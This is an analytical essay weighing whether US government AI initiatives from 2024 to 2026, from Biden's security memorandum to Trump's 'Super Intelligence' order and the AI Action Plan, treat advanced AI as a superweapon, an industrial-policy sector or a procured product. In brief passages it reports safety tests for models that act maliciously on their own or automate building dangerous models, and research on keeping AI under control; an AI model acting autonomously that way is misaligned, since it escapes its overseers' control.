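# US Government AGI Initiatives Measured Against Their Rhetoric

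## Three ways to read official conduct, and what each predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Since October 2024, the US government, under two presidents, has issued orders, passed laws and signed contracts to keep the country ahead in advanced AI. Some of these documents mention AGI by name. Officials have often defended such steps by comparing AI to nuclear technology. Meanwhile, private companies build and own AI and sell it to the public.

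Both facts appeared in a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave on October 24, 2024, to introduce a presidential memorandum on AI. Sullivan likened AI to nuclear and space technology and said, "Private companies are leading the development of AI, not the government." *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark. Officials told the think tank that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired the memorandum. NSC-68, a paper from that period, recommended a massive arms buildup in 1950, but Biden's memorandum contained nothing similar. Within a month, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

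The Trump administration has paired grand language with private ownership even more openly. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the two pages of the order Trump then posted online carried his signature and those of executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House unveiled an accord with the industry the same day, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

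It is strange for officials to leave AI in private hands if they believe it is comparable to the atomic bomb. If they don't believe that, their conduct should follow from some other belief about what AI is.

### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. This is a higher standard than AGI, but official documents conflate the two. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the source of the Manhattan Project proposal, describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase describes AGI and the second describes superintelligence, so a member of Congress could not tell which one the commission wanted to fund.

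In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on future AI, including systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the text in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

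Trump's order applies the federal label "Super Intelligence" (SI) to whatever the US Code already counts as AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the Code's definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. That includes spam filters, so an agency's announcement of a "Super Intelligence" project doesn't indicate how capable the system is. Stanciuc noted that the order leaves existing rules, contracts and grants unchanged. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

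A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the most capable of its time. Biden's memorandum, as CSIS quotes it, used nearly the same words and based the judgment on public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capability. The standard rises as the field advances, so a frontier model of 2024 is not one in 2026. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, introduced a narrower class, the "covered frontier model", without defining it. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies had until August 1, 2026 to write a definition based on a system's cyber capabilities.

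These documents are part of a longer series of initiatives. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, publishes the executive orders in that series, and a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the date of the action plan.

- **October 24, 2024:** Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI.
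- **November 19, 2024:** The U.S.-China commission sends Congress its AGI recommendation.
- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **November 24, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, on AI for scientific research.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.
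- **December 18, 2025:** The fiscal 2026 defense act becomes law, with its Pentagon committee on future AI.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.
- **June 5, 2026:** Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in the national security agencies.
- **September 29, 2026:** Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" order, and the White House unveils the industry accord.

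### The three readings

On the superweapon reading, officials treat advanced AI as a decisive weapon that the state must get first and control, as it did with the atomic bomb. In the Manhattan Project, the government paid for the plants, owned them and classified the work, while private contractors ran much of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then kept fissile material under government ownership. An official who thought AGI would decide wars would have the same reasons to want the same arrangement, since a company that owns a weapon can sell it, leak it or withhold it.

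In a looser version of this reading, officials might hold the same belief but still let companies build the systems, because the companies are ahead, while the state prepares to take control later. This version predicts little about who owns the systems today, but it does predict that the state would guard the models closely, track what each company has, and act forcefully if a company defied it.

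The industrial policy reading treats AI as a strategic industry that private firms own and officials help and steer. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines industrial policy as government policies that explicitly aim to transform the structure of economic activity for some public goal. Officials choose to promote one activity and, usually without saying so, not another. Besides subsidies, the tools it covers include import protection, exemptions from particular regulations, public provision of land or training, and standing roundtables where officials and firms work on a sector's obstacles. Help normally comes with conditions. A firm may have to meet a test beforehand, such as a limit on its size, or deliver something afterwards, such as a set investment or number of jobs.

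National security fits this definition. Juhász and colleagues point out that depending less on foreign semiconductors makes the whole country safer, but no single firm counts that benefit when it picks a supplier. This is a standard reason for the state to step in. Officials making an ordinary case for an industry can therefore be expected to talk about security or a race with China, so such talk cannot by itself support the superweapon reading.

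Industrial policy also doesn't have to cost much. A data center may be profitable only if someone builds a power plant, and the power plant only if someone builds the data center. The government may then only need to bring the two firms together, or guarantee their investments without ever having to pay out. A small federal budget for AI would therefore be strong evidence against the superweapon reading but very weak evidence against the industrial policy reading.

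Juhász and colleagues' definition of industrial policy is too broad for this purpose. It includes large public research efforts such as the American and Soviet space race, so a government crash program to build AGI would also qualify. Private ownership distinguishes the industrial policy reading from such a program. The definition also does not specify a motive. Officials who favor AI companies may be pursuing national growth or repaying lobbyists, and Juhász and colleagues show that simple correlations between policy and results cannot distinguish those cases.

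On the procurement reading, the simplest of the three, officials see AI as a useful commercial product, like cloud storage or office software, that agencies should buy and adopt. They worry about price, reliability, security and dependence on one vendor, as any customer would. Military use is consistent with this reading, because armies also buy trucks and telephones, and a general can think a tool is indispensable without expecting it to decide the next war.

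Each reading makes predictions about five things that outsiders can check.

| | Superweapon | Industrial policy | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The state pays for most of the development | Investors pay; the state adds subsidies, tax relief, land or guarantees | Investors pay for development; agencies pay for what they use |
| **Who owns the systems** | The state, or contractors under its control | Private firms | Private firms |
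| **Who may use them** | Cleared officials and perhaps close allies | Customers at home and in friendly countries, but not rivals | Anyone who buys; agencies may get special versions |
| **Priority over other goals** | Ahead of nearly everything, including trade, civilian industry and other weapons | Ahead of some rules and local objections, in balance with profits and exports | About that of other useful equipment |
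| **When a company refuses the state** | The state compels it or takes over the work | The state bargains, or withdraws its favors | The agency buys from a competitor |

The rows differ in how well they distinguish the three readings. Private ownership counts against the strict superweapon reading, but it can't separate the other two because both predict it. Government help that isn't tied to a purchase does separate them. A tax break for a data center gives an agency nothing it can use, so a government that grants many of them is doing more than buying things for its own use.

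A DX rating, the highest grade under the US defense priorities system, is an unusually exact marker of priority because a supplier that receives a DX order must fill it ahead of all others. The commission wanted the defense secretary to give that rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Granting it would make other military programs wait for chips or electrical equipment, and only a government with something like the superweapon belief would readily accept that delay.

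A company's refusal tests the three readings directly, because officials must then choose between compelling the firm, bargaining with it and buying elsewhere. Refusals are also the rarest kind of evidence and the most easily distorted by unrelated motives, because an official may punish a company out of anger or for political advantage. No single reading has to fit the whole government, since Congress, the Pentagon and the White House can act on different beliefs about the same technology, and an agency can change its mind from one year to the next.

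### Reading a federal budget figure

Most of the numbers in this subject concern who pays, and they are easy to misread. Federal money goes through stages. A budget request is what the president asks for. An appropriation is what Congress grants by law. An obligation is what an agency has legally committed to pay, for instance by signing a contract. Congress also passes authorization acts, such as the yearly defense act, which set up programs and permit spending but usually provide no money. Contracts also have a ceiling, which is the most they may pay if the agency uses every option.

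In a hypothetical case, a department announces a "$1 billion program" to bring AI into its laboratories. The $1 billion is the ceiling of a five-year contract. For the first year, the president requests $200 million and Congress appropriates $120 million. Of that, $80 million comes from an older computing program that the department folds into the new one, so only $40 million is new money. By the end of the year, the department has placed one order under the contract and obligated $50 million. All of these figures are accurate. The department will cite the $1 billion in its press release, but the $50 million is the figure to compare with what a private company has actually committed.

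Presidents can also create duties without funding them. Writing about Biden's memorandum, CSIS pointed out that without new legislation, the executive branch could do little to increase funding for the vast expansion of data centers and power supply that Sullivan called for. More recently, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse for information on AI-related cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service found that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget. The clearinghouse may still do good work, but its funding has to come from money that would otherwise go to something else.

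The government can support an industry through tax breaks. The revenue it gives up, called a tax expenditure, appears in no agency's budget, so appropriations alone will understate industrial policy, which may rely more on tax relief than on grants.

Secrecy also hides spending. A White House official said before the release of Biden's memorandum that part of it would stay classified, and Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure what AI models can do. Officials would have the most to conceal if the superweapon reading were correct, so a thin public record is weaker evidence against that reading than it first appears. But a state program to rival the leading companies would be hard to hide completely, because suppliers and competitors would notice the quantities of chips, electricity and engineers it needed.

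When a government spends scarce money, forgoes an export sale or breaks with a supplier, it gives up something it wanted. Such actions are better evidence of its beliefs than speeches are, because an official can compare AI to the bomb without giving up anything. Even these actions are ambiguous, since the same action can be consistent with several beliefs. A fast permit for a data center, for example, helps a weapons program, a favored industry and an agency that wants cheaper software.

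## What officials said, and the call for a Manhattan Project

The most ambitious American proposal for AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had no power to carry it out. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. Party leaders in Congress appoint its twelve members, who hold hearings and write an annual report. The members can recommend whatever they like, but Congress doesn't have to respond.

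Their November 19, 2024 report made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, counted six on competition in emerging technology. The members put AGI at the top of all 32, asking Congress to "establish and fund" the Manhattan Project-like program. The Washington Times (2024) described the program's aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

The members made two accompanying requests. One was to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to provide the money. Congress usually appropriates funds a year at a time, so an agency can rarely promise at the start to pay for all of a five-year project. Multiyear authority lets it make that promise, and a company that knows the government will buy its computing capacity in 2029 can borrow against the promise in 2025 and start building.

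The other request was the DX rating for items in the AI "ecosystem", a category whose limits are unclear. Besides chips, a data center needs transformers, turbines, cooling equipment and cable, whose suppliers also serve utilities, hospitals and shipyards. If every data center in the country could place a DX order for transformers, data centers would still have to wait for one another, and shipyards would have to wait for all of them.

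The members didn't propose a budget for the program. They also didn't say who would own an AGI, although government ownership was central to how the United States handled the atomic bomb. The program's money would have gone to companies that already led the field. The proposal therefore combined the goal and priority of the superweapon reading with the usual tools of industrial policy. Without a budget, it is impossible to tell which of the two would have dominated in practice.

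### The evidence for a race

A crash program like this makes sense only if AGI is close enough that money spent now will bring it sooner, and if the first country to get it gains an advantage that a rival can't quickly erase. China must also be a serious contender, and a federal program must add something to what private companies are already doing.

The commission's report described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That description covers a range of critical and emerging technologies, so it would be correct if China led in some of them and trailed badly in AI. It also doesn't show that Chinese leaders had set out to build AGI.

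Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal by arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. Plenty of history supports him, but exploiting a technology can mean using it widely as well as inventing it. Electricity and railways changed the balance of power mainly because countries used them widely for decades. Helberg's argument is at least as good a case for getting AI into factories and armies as it is for being first to invent AGI.

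On the day the report came out, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, called its evidence threadbare and objected that an influential commission was using it to call for a militarized race to superintelligence. This criticism seems right about Chinese intentions, at least as it applies to the "neck and neck" judgment.

Governments sometimes have to act before they have proof, and a defender of the commission could cite the first Manhattan Project, which also began on thin evidence. The scientists who urged it on President Roosevelt feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. How much proof a government needs depends on what the action costs, so lawmakers cannot judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a proposal without a budget.

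The commission was weakest on what a federal program would add. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan had said that companies, not the government, were leading AI development, and the commission's choice of who should receive the contracts suggests its members agreed. Private investors were already funding the race among those companies. More public money might have sped them up, but the commission didn't estimate by how much.

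Two of them, vice chair Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the report with Axios (2025) the following February. Axios reported that both parties broadly supported outcompeting China, but that the new administration and Congress meant to leave the AI industry mostly alone. A federal crash program would serve the goal of outcompeting China but would conflict with this hands-off approach. In its next annual report, in November 2025, the commission asked Congress to set a national goal in another field, leadership in quantum computing by 2030.

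### What Congress did with the idea

The defense act for fiscal 2026 was the natural place for Congress to create the program, but the act set up a committee on AGI instead. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that the yearly defense act is one of the few bills Congress always passes, so lawmakers attach AI legislation to it. They counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. Many aim to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and others require it to write standards and policies for the AI it uses.

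Congress even chose a more cautious name for the committee. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have required the defense secretary to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 1, 2026. The act that passed in December keeps the deadline but calls the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and makes AGI one part of its work.

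That work consists of studying and planning. The senior defense officials on the committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, analyze the threats and write policies to reduce the risks, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. According to DefenseScoop (2025), they must examine technologies that could lead to AGI, including frontier models, "world models" that predict how an environment will change, software agents, chips that imitate the structure of the brain, and the infrastructure needed to run new systems at scale. They must also examine how general-purpose AI would affect military operations once it was part of the Pentagon's networks.

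Congress did not define AGI, which makes it harder for the study committee to do one of its main jobs, judging how close AGI is. Lawfare described AGI as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. DefenseScoop used a description from IBM, in which AGI is a hypothetical stage where a system can match or exceed people at any task. The U.S.-China commission had set a stricter standard, a system that beats the sharpest human minds at everything. A system that could do most office work but had never made an important scientific discovery would meet Lawfare's definition but not the commission's, so the committee could defensibly tell Congress either that AGI had arrived or that it was years away.

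The provisions around it are more practical. The Congressional Research Service (2026) summarized two of them in April. One directs the defense secretary to form a team that will write a Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security. The other sets up a task force to build "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which staff can train AI systems and experiment with them. A large customer checking whether a product works would do much the same, so both provisions fit the procurement reading.

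Another provision fits the looser superweapon reading a little better. Lawfare noted that the act requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance for protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. Officials who expected to need these systems in a war would want such guidance. But guidance is a mild way to protect a decisive weapon, and officials also help protect aircraft designs and drug formulas from foreign spies.

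The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's summary of the law. If the Pentagon formed it on time, it should have met at least twice by December 2026. But agencies often miss the deadlines Congress sets, so the report will be better evidence than the statute of whether the committee did its work and what senior officers think AGI would mean for them.

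Some lawmakers wanted to go further. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would add AGI to the duties of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who would run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to "study and prepare for" the technology's effects on national security. The commission had talked of racing to AGI and acquiring it, but under both the 2026 act and this proposal, the Pentagon would prepare for AGI that someone else will build. The lawmakers who wrote these measures take AGI seriously, but they aren't treating it as a weapon that the state must make for itself.

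### Two messages from one administration

Executive officials can do much more than commissioners, and some have made the same comparison. In May 2025 the Energy Department posted on X that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. Six months later Trump invoked the Manhattan Project in the order launching the Genesis Mission.

Energy Department officials have their own reasons to like the phrase "Manhattan Project." The department inherited laboratories that the project created, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. When its officials mention the bomb, they are recalling their own institution's most famous achievement and reminding Congress that those laboratories once did work that justified a great deal of spending. An official can fully believe the comparison and still have these motives, which is one reason the phrase is hard to interpret.

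The Manhattan Project comparison is also vague. The project was secret, government-owned and expensive, and it aimed to build one physical object that would clearly either work or fail. People who call AI the next Manhattan Project may have any of these features in mind, or may only mean that the matter is urgent. The commission meant at least money and priority, because it asked for both. The Energy Department's post described a rivalry and predicted who would win it, but made no request.

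Three months after that post, two of Trump's advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X in August 2025 that believers in a "rapid take-off" had wrongly expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Sacks said the best models were converging on similar performance. He thought this might be the best possible outcome, because competition would keep power from concentrating in one company.

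Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, was blunter just after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed people who had hoped for a great leap. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had effectively proved it wrong.

Even without its forecast, Sacks's argument challenges a premise of the superweapon reading. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years. If competing AI models stay within a few months of each other, the first country or company to reach a given level gets only a short lead, and the state gains little by seizing it. That would be a reason to want many healthy companies and wide use of their products, which is roughly what Sacks recommended.

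These statements also call for caution. Sacks and Krishnan both opposed heavy regulation of AI, and the fear that AGI was near was one of the main arguments for regulating it. Their posts therefore served their interests, just as invoking the Manhattan Project serves the Energy Department's. They were also reacting to the models of August 2025, which later systems have far surpassed. Giella reported that by December 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was warning that superintelligence would arrive soon and urging leaders not to hand society over to it.

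Still, both messages came from the same administration within a few months, and Trump apparently felt no need to make his officials agree on whether AGI was coming. Governments that are actually running a crash program tend to be stricter about this, because an official who publicly calls the goal a distraction makes the program harder to fund and staff.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

In September 2026 Trump imposed a common vocabulary, but officials still did not share a view. He announced the change in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 and wanted the new term used in official documents, according to Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior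 intelligence". More than 50,000 people voted, and 65% preferred "super". Stanciuc, who described these steps, noted that the order mentions no other consultation.

Trump signed the order on September 29, after a White House summit with technology executives (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He signed it a week after the first speech.

The executive order requires agencies to call AI “Super Intelligence” in letters, websites, reports and policy papers "to the maximum extent permitted by law", according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October client alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. Dickey (2026) describes the immediate change as linguistic in *AI by any other name?*.

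In the order's opening passage, Trump writes that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence, and presents them as the start of a new era. A reader would take this as a claim about the most capable models in the world. But the operative definition is still the statutory one, which includes spam filters, so the order gives thousands of systems a name for a reason that applies to only a handful.

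A new definition could have fixed this. Kratsios had until November 28 to propose one and to recommend whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. On December 6, Giella was still using the statutory wording to define "Super Intelligence". Congress would have to pass an act before any new definition changed the law.

Limiting "Super Intelligence" to systems that outperform the best human experts would make the term meaningful, but it would exclude most of the software that agencies now describe with it. If the term continues to cover everything, agencies won't have to change their websites, but the public will learn nothing from it. Wiley's lawyers expect Kratsios to build on his September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, which was about economic growth, scientific discovery and competitiveness. None of those topics provides a capability threshold for the definition.

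Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards for AI, said it was updating its communications. The State Department now describes Pax Silica, a program to secure the supply chain for AI, as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", but Giella found "AI" four times further down the same page. When the Energy Department announced new awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed still had "AI" in their descriptions. The White House has also used the new term for a children's competition, and a federal task force that recently published guidance on corporate compliance has the term in its name.

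The new term mainly burdens people who have to read government documents closely. Dickey pointed out that laws, contracts, company policies and supplier questionnaires will go on using "AI", so compliance staff will have to manage two vocabularies that may not always refer to the same systems. Wiley's lawyers expect the new term to spread to procurement documents and warned that it could diverge from international standards and state laws. That happened at once in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on September 30 to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it.

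### What the words can show

Before the order, officials chose whether to call a system superintelligent, so an observer could learn something when one did. Few officials used the term, and those who did stood out, though they might have been exaggerating. Now every federal employee who writes about AI is supposed to use it. Mentions of "Super Intelligence" in federal documents will rise steeply after September 2026 because employees are following the order.

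On October 8, Trump posted that people who still said "artificial intelligence" were "THE ENEMY". White House staff were still using the term themselves, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which relayed an Axios report. Since then, a speaker's choice of term has indicated political loyalty at least as much as their view of what AI can do. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised in December that from the next year Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. He defended the term's technical meaning by making an exception for a frontier language model that had reached superintelligence or come close. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported a milder form of the same objection from experts who found "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

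Trump's own comments are ambiguous. On December 4 he said he preferred "super" because it was more accurate, then added that it "might be too super" at times and called for a little caution. He may have been expressing a real worry about control, as listeners who already hold the superweapon reading will assume, or joking about the name.

People who sincerely believe in the power of AI can still disagree about what to do about it. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. The U.S.-China commission shared his belief that the technology could change the world, but it called for a race. Even proof that every senior official expected superintelligence within a few years would not show whether they meant to build it, buy it, slow it down or leave it to the market.

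Talk about AGI has had some effect on what the government does. In November 2024, AI companies used the term far more than legislators did. Thirteen months later, a federal statute used it and assigned a committee of senior officials to consider the subject. The commission was not the only cause, because companies were also talking about AGI constantly and their models were improving. But a proposal at the top of an official report gives a senator something to cite, and an idea that has appeared in one defense act is easier to put into the next.

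Officials' statements to other governments about what they want are more revealing. The best example is Kratsios's speech of September 23, which he gave at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, where a comparison with nuclear weapons would have been natural. In 1946 the United States had proposed to the UN a plan to place atomic energy under international control. Kratsios argued that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that might hold back innovation, according to Wiley's summary. He pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses, and he promoted American AI technology to the countries present. A state might refuse international control of a weapon it hoped to keep for itself, but it would be much less likely to recommend that weapon to other countries as a product.

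## What the presidential memoranda and the AI Action Plan order agencies to do

Presidential directives are better evidence of what a government wants than speeches, because they can order agencies to act. Three documents set the general direction on advanced AI. Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and the Trump White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which rescinded and replaced Biden's. Such memoranda bind the agencies they address, within the limits of the law and the funding Congress has approved. The Action Plan has less force because it consists of recommendations that agencies still have to turn into rules, contracts or programs.

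The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" appear in none of the three documents. Their absence is most surprising in Trump's memorandum, because Congress had used the term AGI in the defense act six months earlier. The memorandum gave the Pentagon a long list of tasks but did not mention the committee that Congress had created to study AGI.

The absence of a term like "AGI" is weak evidence, though, because officials can prepare for a technology without naming it. David Sacks, who signed the Action Plan, publicly dismissed talk of a rapid takeoff a month later. It is more useful to ask who would build, pay for and control frontier AI under each document.

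### Biden's memorandum

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) wrote that a "paradigm shift" in AI had occurred "mostly outside of Government". He noted that American national security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. In AI, however, private companies held much of the computing power and expertise. Biden told agencies to help these companies stay ahead of foreign rivals and to use what they made, rather than try to overtake them.

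The memorandum makes a nearly textbook argument for industrial policy. It warns that competitors might soon devote resources to AI research that American developers could not match without supportive government policies. It gave the president's economic adviser 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the sources of the private sector's advantage and recommend ways to protect that advantage. The assessment could cover chips, capital, skilled workers and electricity, but the government would have needed to study its own laboratories and staff if it planned to build AGI itself.

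Biden also made letting highly skilled foreigners work in the United States a national security priority. He told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to attract experts in AI and chips, and he wanted agencies to meet within 90 days about faster visas. Neither of Trump's documents contains a similar order. The Manhattan Project also depended on foreign-born scientists, but they worked on the government's bomb, while the experts Biden wanted could work for any company or university that hired them.

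The orders on computing came a little closer to a state program. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities and, "where appropriate", build some that could handle frontier AI. The Energy Department also had 180 days to launch a pilot project to evaluate federated AI at the scale of a frontier model. Federated AI spreads training over several sites instead of gathering all the data and chips in one place. Good results would have made a government-built frontier model more practical, but Biden didn't order anyone to build one. He did tell the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits and better incentives for data centers and the power lines that serve them.

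A government that saw frontier models as weapons would be especially worried about spies. The memorandum uses the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a powerful model. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Biden gave officials 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities that would help agencies spot foreign threats to the AI industry, and 180 days to list the most plausible ways foreigners could disrupt the industry's supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to critical technical artifacts.

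These measures fit the looser superweapon reading, in which the state lets companies build AI but guards it closely. They are fairly mild, however, since the companies kept the model weights and nothing in the public text required a company to protect them. People who worked on the atomic bomb had to accept clearances and secrecy.

Testing was also voluntary. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, an office within the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for developers. He asked it to pursue, within 180 days, pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation". The testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last of these is the closest the memorandum comes to superintelligence, since many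 people who expect superintelligence think AI systems will do much of the work of creating it.

The same part of the memorandum also covers nuclear weapons, but for a different reason than the speeches do. The Energy Department had 120 days to start developing rapid tests of whether a model could add to nuclear and radiological dangers. It then had to tell the president whether officials needed to do more to protect secrets under the Atomic Energy Act. The concern was that a commercial model might help someone build a bomb or reveal classified knowledge, and officials can take that danger seriously without thinking that the model is itself a weapon the state should own.

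Much of the rest of Biden's memorandum is about adopting AI. A working group had 210 days to recommend procurement changes that would speed up purchases and let companies without experienced contracting staff compete. Biden paired this with a framework of controls, which had to specify prohibited uses of AI and minimum safeguards for "high impact" ones. Agencies could waive some safeguards for critical missions. Each agency needed a chief AI officer and had to inventory its high-impact systems every year.

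Later readers have treated this as a cautious document. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's replacement for it as a shift in priority from careful governance to speed of adoption, and Trump complained that previous administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy". Its list of controls supports that reading. But the difference between the two presidents is smaller than Trump's complaint suggests. Biden also warned that the United States would lose ground to its competitors unless it acted with "responsible speed", and he told agencies to speed up their approval of AI systems.

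Biden's memorandum also supports the CSIS analysts' point that a president can fund little without new laws. He told agencies to use "existing authorities" to invest in AI and to report whether they needed new ones, and the closing section makes every order subject to available appropriations.

### The Action Plan's race

The tone was very different nine months later in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump's opening statement calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the introduction likens the AI contest to the space race. Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed the plan. In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford (2025) read the plan as treating AI dominance as a foundation of American national security.

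The three signers of the AI Action Plan wrote that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would win the AI race, set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. A country gets the largest ecosystem by having more chips, software and customers than its rivals, much as companies compete over operating systems. Unlike the race to the moon or a race to build the first AGI, this race has no finish line, so the country in second place can keep competing for years.

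The AI Action Plan describes the bottleneck as slow adoption, especially in large organizations, and "not necessarily the availability of models." It calls for American industry to develop a "try-first" culture.

The plan's support for open-weight models, whose weights anyone in the world may download and modify, is even harder to fit into the superweapon reading. The White House encouraged American companies to release such models and hoped that businesses and researchers abroad would adopt them as standards. It also let developers decide whether to release their models openly. No government would encourage a contractor to publish the design of a decisive weapon. Officials could consistently favor open models and worry about a later, much stronger system, but the plan sets no capability level at which the encouragement would stop.

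The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under innovation, officials propose to remove regulations, fund research and give frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, the electric grid and chip factories, and compares AI to the "general-purpose technologies of the past". Under the international pillar, officials propose to sell American AI to friendly countries and keep advanced chips from adversaries. Trump issued orders on permits and exports the day the plan was released.

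A few items do resemble preparations for a superweapon. One heading in the plan calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, able to resist attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The plan's stated reasons are that future AI systems could have "vastly expanded capabilities" and that agencies will use AI on some of their most sensitive data. Any intelligence service would want to protect such data even if the software were ordinary. Under this heading, the plan recommends that officials write technical standards for such data centers and encourage agencies to use classified computing, but it doesn't recommend building anything.

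Another item in the Action Plan would have the Pentagon negotiate agreements with cloud companies and other operators for priority access to computing in a national emergency. Defense One (2025) overstated this when it reported that the plan "grants" the access. The Pentagon has had a similar arrangement with airlines since the 1950s, in which they commit aircraft that the military can call on in a crisis. The U.S.-China commission's proposed DX rating would have favored data centers as buyers, whereas the Action Plan would put the Pentagon ahead of the data centers' other customers.

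The plan also calls for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which a government that feared losing a race to AGI would want. The same part of the plan calls for regular comparisons of how widely American, competing and hostile national security agencies have adopted AI. Officials were therefore tracking who used AI well at least as closely as who might make a decisive breakthrough.

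The AI Action Plan's research proposals include work on interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model, and on keeping AI systems under control. The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. People who fear superintelligence want the same research, but the plan justifies it by the need for reliable tools in defense and other high-stakes work.

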